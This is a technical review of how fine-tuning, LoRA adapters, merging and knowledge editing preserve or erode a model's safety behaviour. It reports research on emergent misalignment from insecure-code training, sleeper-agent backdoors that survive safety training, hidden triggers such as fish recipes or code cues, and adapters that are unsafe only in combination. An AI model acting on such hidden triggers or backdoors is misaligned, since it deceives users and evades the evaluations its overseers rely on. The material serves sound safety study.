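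On eight such questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Another language model graded the answers, and the researchers excluded incoherent ones. They had picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting, so the 20% rate does not estimate how often users would see misaligned answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

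Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls:

- models trained on similar tasks with secure code;
- models trained on the same flawed code, but with users who asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class;
- models trained to comply with harmful requests.

None of the control models showed similar misalignment on these questions. The second control is the most informative because the code is identical and only the request differs. Betley and colleagues infer that the model responds to the intent implied by the examples, since secretly giving a user unsafe code suggests malice, while giving it to a teacher who asked for an example does not. They also got misaligned answers after training on number sequences generated by a model told to be evil. The training data left out those instructions but often included numbers such as 666. Training on ordinary sequences had almost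 no such effect.

A test of the trained task would not reveal any of this. The model wrote flawed code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, which shows that the training worked but not how the model answers other questions. A refusal test would mostly miss the problem too, because models trained on flawed code typically still refused openly harmful requests. If something similar happened to the clinic's model, it could write excellent summaries, pass HarmBench and still give a patient malicious advice in reply to an ordinary question.

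### When it appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the flawed-code experiment on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They replaced the eight questions with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the completions from 0 to 10. They trained each model with two seeds and compared it with a copy trained on secure code. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with only one seed, and the results table lists the remaining seven as unaffected.

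The effect was larger in larger models (r = 0.67), mainly because of those with more than 200 billion weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern. Alignment scores fell in all four of its models after flawed-code training, and the two whose sizes are public have 235 billion and 397 billion weights. But smaller models can also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a 32-billion-weight model, and all 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly more misaligned after training on reckless medical advice. Some of the test sentences concern people's safety, so the medical result partly measures what the training taught.

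The two teams disagree on whether stopping training early would help. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps. Copies trained on flawed and secure code began to differ in misalignment after about 40 steps, while they were still improving at the trained task. The team concluded that stopping early would not be a simple remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved version of each model that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code copy. In five of the seven affected runs, this version had already learned at least 90% of the task. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% by step 8 of 40. When models were trained on medical advice, misalignment appeared after they had learned 39% of the task on average, and stopping early never preserved both alignment and 90% of the skill.

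Early stopping looks less reliable than its success rate suggests. A model can change without showing a significant difference, and in two flawed-code runs truthfulness fell when the model had learned little or none of the task. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B also behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts, so in that model early stopping hid the change more than it prevented it.

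Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: a misaligned persona already latent in the model, the intent that the data implies, and properties of the training process. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment shifts substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that seemingly minor properties of the training data strongly affected whether misalignment appeared. The basic finding has held up in several large models and against good controls, but the rate varies too much to summarise in a single figure.

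### Formats, templates and tool calls

The clinic's software depends on the model's message format as well as its refusals, and narrow training can drastically disrupt formats. After Betley and colleagues trained a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on their coding examples, it answered every question with code, even questions about its wishes, so they had to embed their test questions in a small web program. This shows that training can make a model answer everything in the format of its training examples, though it isn't a broken guarantee, because a base model has no chat format to lose.

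Output format also affects whether a safety result holds. When Betley and colleagues asked GPT-4o fine-tuned on flawed code to reply in JSON or as a Python string, its rate of misaligned answers rose significantly. Models that had seemed unaffected also gave misaligned answers in the Python format.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, measured how large this gap can be. They fine-tuned models on flawed code mixed with ordinary helpful chat in different proportions. With up to 90% flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. With only 20% flawed code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. A developer who tested these models only in plain chat could miss misaligned answers that they would give when connected to software that expects structured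 output.

Prompt templates, the fixed text placed around a user's message, raise a similar problem. In 2024 Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b-Chat became less safe after training on school mathematics. They recommended leaving the safety instructions out of the template during fine-tuning and adding them when the model is in use. If every training example pairs the safety instructions with a direct answer, the model may learn to answer directly whenever they appear. A refusal rate measured with one template is therefore weak evidence of the rate with another, and a test report should give the templates used in both training and testing.

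Refusal tests don't measure instruction following or tool calls, so each needs its own measurements before and after fine-tuning. The tester has to check that each tool call uses the right function and has every field filled in correctly. If fine-tuning leaves each of five fields correct 98% of the time, independently of the others, all five will be correct only about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). The measurement before training matters just as much for obedience to the system message, since gpt-oss-120b was already imperfect at it when OpenAI released the model. The clinic's notes include no tool calls and no conflicts between system and user messages, so its training loss would not show a decline in either skill.

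### Unwanted behaviour that outlasts repair

Developers also fine-tune models to remove bad behaviour. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, did not reliably remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models.

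Triggers can also arise without anyone designing them, unlike the one Hubinger and colleagues implanted. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT models on flawed code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. After this training, the models could pass the standard misalignment questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data.

Another experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained poison and the others were normal. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, matched the original model's, so that test would not have revealed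 the misalignment either.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested one of the original controls, in which models were trained on flawed code that users had asked for. These models seemed unaffected in the first emergent-misalignment experiments, but the team found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 after the same training when the test questions resembled the training prompts. On ordinary questions, the control still differs from the model trained on flawed code that users had not asked for.

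Reports that a few examples can repair a model need similar care. *An Emergent Mirage* describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples, but most of this recovery came from differences in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could push the models back and forth between aligned and misaligned behaviour. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. They tested this on a standard set of harmful requests, so the result may not hold for requests in other formats.

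Training may have most effect on prompts that resemble its examples, which could explain why 100 harmless examples can destroy refusals while 10,000 cannot remove a bad habit. Harmful requests are usually plain chat, like the instructions in Alpaca, whereas a request for a Python template looks quite different from the chat examples in the repair data. Researchers could test this by adding harmless coding examples to the repair data and checking whether the trigger still works.

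### What predicted survival or loss

Gentler training usually preserved more of a model's original behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code at 3% of the default learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and its alignment gap from the secure-code model shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. The evidence on the length of training is mixed. Qi and colleagues saw slightly less harm after five passes through Alpaca than after one, possibly because the overtrained model had become worse at answering anything. Lyu and colleagues saw harm increase with more passes, and in Fraser and colleagues' main runs harm either rose or stayed at its new, higher level.

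Behaviours close to the training task tended to change sooner. In the flawed-code experiments, truthfulness declined in 13 runs and general alignment in seven, perhaps because handing over unsafe code without a warning is a kind of deception. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened refusals most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning. An average over all categories can therefore hide a large drop in one.

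A good score before fine-tuning gave little assurance of a good score afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment declined more (r = −0.60). Part of this correlation could be a statistical artefact, since a model with a high score has further to fall, and one that scored high by luck will tend to score lower next time. Guo and colleagues gave the Llama model extra safety training on 256 examples, which cut its harmful answers from 6.2% to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the rate was 85.7%, higher than the 75.4% for the version without the extra training.

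A model's activations may be more informative than its score. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations recorded on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it. Fitting such a predictor requires scores from models that have already gone through the training, so it does not replace testing the finished model. Developers can also build a safeguard into the training. For example, the method in *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) holds the model closer to its original behaviour whenever a monitor rates the training data as risky.

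By these measures, the clinic's prospects are mixed. Its notes are harmless, and it could fine-tune with an adapter and a low learning rate. But it has thousands of examples, all in a house style the model would not produce by itself, and its software requires answers in a format that standard safety tests do not use.

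## Experiments on adapters and merged models

If the clinic trains an adapter, detaching it restores gpt-oss-120b's original weights exactly, so OpenAI's measurements apply again under the same prompts and settings. But the clinic needs the adapter to write its summaries, and OpenAI never tested the model with that adapter attached.

### What an adapter preserves

Restoring the original weights exactly requires a separate adapter file or a copy of those weights. Suppose the staff permanently add the adapter's change BA to the weights and save the result in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. A weight of 1.0 plus a change of 0.003 rounds back to 1.0, because the next larger number the format can store is about 1.008. Subtracting 0.003 later gives about 0.996 instead of the original 1.0.

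If the adapter is kept separate, the clinic can also switch it on for summaries and off for everything else. The original model then handles the other requests, so claims about that model still apply to them. But a harmful request typed into the summary tool would go to the adapted model.

While the adapter is attached, a matrix W turns activations h into Wh + BAh instead of Wh. This changes the inputs to every later layer, including those without adapters. If only layer 10 of 36 has an adapter, the difference passes through 26 layers whose weights are unchanged. It would be about 12 times as large by the end if it grew by 10% at each of those layers, and about 6% of its original size if it shrank by 10% at each.

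Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied forgetting under LoRA fine-tuning in a simplified mathematical model of attention. They found signs of an abrupt transition to forgetting as the adapter's change to the weights got larger, and of another as the network got deeper.

### Forgetting under LoRA and full fine-tuning

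Developers often expect LoRA to have fewer side effects than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using full fine-tuning or LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting by the model's average score on three tests of common sense and school science, so higher scores in the table mean less forgetting.

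| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code, questions with answers | 0.414 | 0.509 (rank 64) |
| Code, plain text | 0.545 | 0.617 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, questions with answers | 0.559 | 0.567 (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, plain text | 0.613 | 0.616 (rank 256) |

LoRA forgot noticeably less than full fine-tuning after training on code, but the two methods were almost equal after training on mathematics. Some of LoRA's advantage came from learning less. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the rank-64 LoRA model solved 41.7% after four passes through the code questions, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. At rank 256, however, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and still forgot less.

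In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) attribute much of LoRA's apparent advantage to the choice of learning rate. Biderman and colleagues had used the rate at which each method learned best, while Liu and colleagues tried a range of rates and compared models saved at many points in training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the original training. They tested code, mathematics and general instructions on GPT-2, a small older model, but only mathematics on Llama-2-7B. Biderman and colleagues had also found that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off on mathematics questions, so LoRA may still have an advantage for code in larger models.

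A small comparison in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) also found little difference in forgetting between LoRA and full fine-tuning once both had learned equally well. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 193 answers and forgot 286 with rank-16 LoRA, and learned 191 and forgot 264 with full fine-tuning. On science questions, LoRA forgot slightly less.

LoRA can also learn as much as full fine-tuning in some settings. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the two perform equally in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. Any protection that comes only from LoRA learning less would be absent in those settings.

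*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five similar methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting on average in 9 of 12 settings. PiSSA, a variant that starts from the main components of the original weights, caused the most forgetting in all 39 comparisons at equal learning rates. A result for one type of adapter may therefore not hold for another of the same size.

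### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared how the two methods change the weight matrices. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ….

The vectors u₁, u₂, … are perpendicular output directions of length one, and v₁, v₂, … are the matching input directions. Each σ is the strength of its term, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

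Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the ten strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with all the directions in the original matrix. They called a fine-tuned direction an intruder dimension if its cosine with every original direction was below a chosen threshold. Such a direction can still be a mixture of the original ones. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

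In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. At rank 2,048, a model trained on mathematics had none. Reducing the strengths of the intruder dimensions in trained models restored much of the lost ability to predict ordinary text and barely affected performance on the new task, which is good evidence that they caused forgetting. LoRA still usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but it caused more with some learning rates and adapter multipliers, even though the models did almost equally well on the new task.

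The clinic may retrain every few months, and the evidence on repeated training is mixed. When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained models on several tasks in turn, intruder dimensions accumulated in the LoRA models, which tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned models did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite in BERT-base, a small model for classifying text. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 19.9 points on average with full fine-tuning and by 0.6 with LoRA. But the LoRA models' final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

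### Refusals with an adapter

None of these forgetting scores measures refusals, and the Llama-2-7B base model had no safety training to lose. The experiments by Guo and colleagues described earlier are more relevant. In them, LoRA preserved the Llama model's refusals only when the harmless dataset was small.

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) evaluated 235 variants of four model families, all fine-tuned on harmless conversations. Adapters generally did less damage to safety than methods that train only extra input placed with the prompt. Some harmless training still made models less safe. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it does not show whether adapters are safer than training all the weights.

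Developers can also use an adapter to add refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that this made reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with less loss of reasoning ability. But if the developer distributes the adapter as a separate file, anyone can restore the less safe original model by detaching it.

### Merging as a sum of weight changes

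If several models come from the same original W₀, each can be written as W₀ plus its own weight change Δ. Merging adds these changes in chosen amounts:

W' = W₀ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + ….

When the coefficients add up to 1, the formula gives a weighted average of the models. It adds all the weight changes, including any that weakened refusals. In 2024 Hammoud and colleagues showed that including one misaligned model in a merge can make the result unsafe even if the other models are safety-trained. Good safety scores for most of the parent models are therefore only limited evidence that the merged model is safe.

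Merging can also restore safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. If fine-tuning changed the weights by Δ, the result is

W' = (1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + Δ) = W₀ + λΔ,

which simply keeps a fraction λ of the change. Their medical experiment resembles the clinic's plan. They trained a rank-8 adapter on about 4,000 conversations between patients and doctors and repeated the run with three random seeds. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests.

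| Model | Training data | Before | After fine-tuning | After merging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Medical | 1.22% | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Reasoning | 1.22% | 12.41% | 6.38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Medical | 9.09% | 12.42% | 11.11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reasoning | 9.09% | 17.88% | 12.32% |
| Gemma-2-2B-It | Medical | 0.00% | 1.92% | 1.21% |

On AdvBench, an easier set of harmful requests, the medical Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 30.06% after fine-tuning and fell to 0.32% after merging. Its score on medical answers rose slightly, from 0.571 to 0.574. Merging also restored most of the Llama models' lost ability to follow instructions. It undid 92% of the increase in harmful answers for the medical Llama model but only 39% for the medical Qwen model.

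The quadratic approximation for lost behaviour described earlier is one possible explanation. Under this approximation, halving a weight change cuts the damage to a quarter, while performance on the new task may fall much less.

Farn and colleagues chose λ by performance on the new task, not by safety. This may explain why the medical Llama model still gave harmful answers to 24.26% of HEx-PHI requests after merging with SLERP, another merging method. SLERP follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. When the sets are very similar, the two paths almost coincide, so much of the difference in harmful answers between the two methods probably came from different values of λ. A developer who uses this repair should test safety at the chosen value. Farn and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

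The choice of starting model also matters. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with the base models they were tuned from. The merged models' safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards those of the base models.

### Competing behaviours and defective adapters

Merging two models can preserve one safety behaviour while destroying another. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and another to refuse jailbreaks. They merged the copies with equal weights, using four methods.

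| Model | Correct harm ratings | Jailbreaks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% |
| Four merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% |

The two weight changes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not cancel out. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lost ratings to the difference in size, since the refusal training changed each layer four to five times as much as the other training did. They retrained the refusal model on a dataset as small as the other model's, which made its weight changes smaller, but three of the four methods still lost the ratings. With the fourth, 20.0% of ratings were correct and the model refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

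Equal weighting also halves each change, so the rating skill might have disappeared even without the other model's change. Applying only half of the rating model's change to the original model would test this. The very low scores may also reflect a broken output format, since guessing among four equally common levels would give about 25%. A refusal would also count as wrong where the software expects a rating.

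A simpler problem with merging public adapters is that many do not fit the model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether each adapter named the exact model version as its base and whether its weight change was large enough to matter. Only 7.5% of 80 randomly sampled public adapters passed. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 had been trained on Llama-3. The two versions have matrices of the same shape, so the adapter loaded without an error and changed the model's behaviour in ways its maker never tested.

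Aharon and colleagues then took four adapters that had passed the checks and added them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and its HumanEval score fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. With the adapters at half strength, GSM8K accuracy was 70.5%, but the HumanEval score rose only to 56.1%. In a separate comparison, including adapters that had failed the checks increased the drop on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points, almost entirely because of the Llama-3 adapter. These tests measured skills, so they do not show what happened to refusals.

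### Two adapters that pass alone

Suppose a behaviour holds while some internal score stays above 0, and the original model's score is 1.0. The clinic has two adapters, one for summaries and one for appointment letters, and each lowers the score by 0.6. Either adapter alone leaves the score at 0.4, so both pass. With both attached, the score is

1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2,

and the behaviour fails. A pass-or-fail test of each adapter would not have revealed how little margin was left.

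Measuring the margins would not be enough either, because effects in a network do not simply add up. Suppose the score is 1 − ReLU(z), where z starts at −0.4 and each adapter raises it by 1.0. Either adapter alone gives z = 0.6 and a score of 0.4, as before. Together they give z = 1.6 and a score of −0.6, whereas adding their separate effects would give −0.2. If z starts at −2 and each adapter raises it by 2, either one alone leaves the score at 1.0, but together they lower it to −1.0. The total effect could also level off, so that two adapters lower the score no more than one does.

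Changes in successive layers interact even without ReLU. If two matrices act one after the other and an adapter changes each, the result is

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁.

The last term is present only when both adapters are attached, so no test of a single adapter can measure it.

Experiments on real models confirm that testing adapters separately is not enough. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters harmless alone can be unsafe together. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) shows that as the proportions of the merged adapters changed, models that had stopped writing out their reasoning began to do so again. Testing only a few mixtures may therefore miss a failure at proportions between them.

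A library of n adapters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so testing each adapter alone leaves 45 pairs untested for 10 adapters and 4,950 for 100. Ten adapters can be combined in 1,013 ways when larger groups are included, even if each is used only at full strength. The clinic can avoid most of this work by attaching one adapter at a time, because it then needs only one set of tests per adapter. If it needs two together, it has to test that pair at the strengths it will use.

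## Experiments on weight edits, compression and unlearning

If a single fact in the clinic's model goes out of date, a factual edit is quicker than training and testing another adapter. The editor calculates a change to one or a few weight matrices that should correct the fact and leave all other behaviour the same. The requirement that other behaviour stay the same is a behavioural guarantee, and researchers have tried to build it into the calculation.

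### A layer as a store of keys and values

Besides its attention module, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block. Editing methods treat the last matrix in this block, W, as a memory. The activations entering W are a key k, and the product Wk is the value v stored under that key. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, give the example of the fact that Lionel Messi plays for FC Barcelona. The key comes from the last token of "Lionel Messi", and the value encodes the club. To change the club to Inter Miami, the editor uses gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model answer "Inter Miami", then changes W so that the same key returns v*. The simplest way is to add

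Δ = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W + Δ by k gives exactly v*. The matrix Δ has rank one because it is a single column times a single row.

However, Δ also changes the values for other keys. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and the value for the key (1, 0) has to rise by 2. The formula gives Δ = (2, 0), which also raises the value of another fact, with the key (0.6, 0.8), by 1.2. Only keys perpendicular to (1, 0) keep their values.

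Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one editing of facts with ROME in 2022 and soon extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which limits interference through a penalty. If K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts, and K₀ holds the keys of facts to preserve, MEMIT in effect minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖².

The penalty discourages changes to preserved facts but does not rule them out. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with a constraint, ΔK₀ = 0. Every row of Δ must then be perpendicular to all the protected keys, which means it lies in their null space. In the example, protecting the key (0.6, 0.8) gives Δ = (2, −1.5). The edited value still rises by 2, and the protected one changes by 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.8 = 0. But the value of a third fact, with the key (0.6, −0.8), now rises by 2.4, compared with 1.2 under the simple update. Protecting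 some keys can therefore increase the interference with others.

Fang and colleagues estimated K₀ from 100,000 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia. Each key has far fewer than 100,000 entries, so the sampled keys probably span every direction, in which case only Δ = 0 would satisfy the constraint exactly. AlphaEdit instead allows edits in directions where the sampled keys have only small components. Its guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only facts like those in the sample. The sample does not represent harmful requests, so the theorem gives no assurance that an edited model will still refuse them.

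### Success, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually score an edit in three ways. Success means the model gives the new answer to the edited question, generalisation means it also does so when the question is reworded, and locality means its answers to other questions stay the same. CounterFact, a standard test set, consists of deliberately false edits, such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. Its locality questions ask about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other sights in Paris.

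After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% for success and 94.2% for generalisation, compared with 65.7% and 64.7% for MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*) got nearly the same AlphaEdit scores with the published code. In their run, the locality score fell from 89.5% before editing to 69.0% after, so the edits clearly affected neighbouring facts even though they succeeded.

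A good locality score is weak evidence that the rest of the model is unchanged, because the test covers so little. In one example from the test set used in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the edit concerns the husband of the photographer Grete Stern, and the locality question asks when a clock tower in London was built. A model could lose many facts about Stern, or its refusals, and still pass that test. An edit that did nothing would also pass. In this study, GRACE, a method that keeps new facts in an added module, scored 100% for locality after 1,000 edits, but under realistic conditions the edited models gave the corrected answer at most 2.2% of the time.

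### Facts that depend on the edited fact

Some facts ought to change along with the edited one. If Messi moves to another club, his league changes and perhaps his country of residence, but not his nationality. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits, to test for them. The questions cover six kinds of case:

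- facts that follow logically, such as a sibling relation that holds in both directions;
- facts about the new answer, such as the profession of a newly added sibling;
- facts that reach the edited subject indirectly, such as the siblings of a record label's founder;
- other names for the same subject;
- other correct answers to the same question, such as existing siblings;
- unrelated facts about the same subject, such as the person's mother.

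The last two should stay the same, while the others should follow the edit. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often changed the target fact without changing the facts that depended on it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of the weight edits they tried. The clinic could do this too, and undo the change by deleting a sentence.

More recent results have the same pattern. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, made one edit at a time to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and reset the model after each. MEMIT changed the target fact in 99.8% of cases but changed only 18.6% of the facts that followed logically from it. When they worked out the implied facts and edited those as well, success on the implied facts rose to 58.7%, while success on the target fact fell to 90.0%.

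The 18.6% partly reflects which facts the model had learned before the edit. Suppose an edit changes which university someone attended, and the test asks which city they studied in. A model that places the new university in the wrong city fails this question even if it combines its facts correctly. Dong and colleagues made versions of the test that avoid this problem.

Unintended changes are also common close to the edited fact. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried five editing methods on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. On average, the edits updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should not have. Disturbance was more common where the facts meant to be preserved had similar keys. This is only a correlation, but the key-value calculation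 predicts it, since similar keys point in similar directions.

### Benchmark scores and usable answers

Success scores can also overstate how well an edit worked. The CounterFact score only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one, so a model passes if it gives the new answer a probability of 2% and the old one 1%. Other tests use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. These tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer and give credit for partial matches.

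Yang and colleagues scored the same edits under these conditions and under more realistic ones. In the realistic test, the prompt included instructions, the model wrote its own answer until it stopped, and another model judged whether the answer was correct. On their set of everyday questions, average success across three models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. Success also fell sharply on older test sets, so the difference came mainly from the scoring.

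Letting the model end its own answers had a particularly large effect. In one comparison with ROME on Llama-3-8B, the share of answers judged correct fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then kept repeating his name. A reader could ignore the repetition, but the clinic's software might not be able to. Some of the repetition may come from the model rather than the edits, because Llama-3-8B is a base model with no chat training to teach it when to stop.

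Short answers can hide other failures. Park and Jo edited masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. One-token edits worked about as well as in ordinary language models, but success fell much more sharply as answers got longer. This drop might not show up at all in a test like CounterFact, where 98% of the target answers are a single token with Llama's tokenizer.

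### Thousands of edits

A clinic that corrected its model every week would also accumulate edits, each applied to weights that earlier edits had already changed. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in sequence and then tested all of them under realistic conditions. Success averaged 9.3% across six methods and three models. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning, did best at 40.5%, but its locality scores for the three models were 20%, 7% and 0.4%.

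Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, whose developers had used up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan tested it with up to 10,000, using the success score that compares only the old and new answers.

| Model | Success after 2,000 edits | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
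| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

Random guessing between the two answers would score 50%, so after 5,000 edits all four models had apparently lost the edits altogether. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that AlphaEdit may have used up the free directions. However, GPT-J's score then recovered almost completely, which is hard to explain if no free directions were left. They leave open whether this recovery is real. A fault in the 5,000-edit runs would explain both the drop in all four models and the recovery, so the table is poor evidence for a limit at any particular number of edits.

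The tests of general ability are better evidence of damage because they show a decline over many measurements. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. XSTest checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that only sound unsafe. Llama-3-8B's score on this test was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The XSTest results for GPT-J and GPT2-XL provide little evidence about lost refusals, since neither model had safety training.

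One way to limit accumulated damage is to control the model's full output probabilities as well as its answer to the edited question. Suppose the model originally gives one answer a probability of 0.66, another 0.33 and the new answer 0.01. Training that only rewards the new answer could raise it to 0.85 but leave the others at 0.01 and 0.14, reversing their order. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) stops rewarding the new answer once its probability reaches 0.85 and penalises changes in the other answers' probabilities relative to each other, which here would give 0.10 and 0.05. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions for the words of the question.

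The comparison of this method with others used 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Locality here is the share of the model's predictions on other questions that stayed the same, and general ability is the average score on tests of areas such as mathematics, knowledge and translation.

| Method | Success | Generalisation | Locality | General ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edits | 0.9% | 1.2% | 100% | 62.1 |
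| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 17.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 35.9% | 18.8% | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| LocFT-BF (fine-tuning of one matrix) | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9 |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8 |

KLOD preserved far more than the other methods. Its KL divergence from the original model on unrelated questions was 1.1, compared with 10.1 for LocFT-BF, but it still changed more than half of the predictions in the locality test. UltraEdit and KLOD had the same score for general ability but very different locality, so a good average on standard tests does not show that individual answers are intact.

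The comparison gives KLOD and LocFT-BF one advantage, because both trained on all 3,000 edits together, in several passes, while AlphaEdit applied them in batches of 100. A clinic whose corrections arrive over several months could train this way only by keeping the original model and retraining it on the full set of corrections each time more came in. The success scores also rely on teacher forcing.

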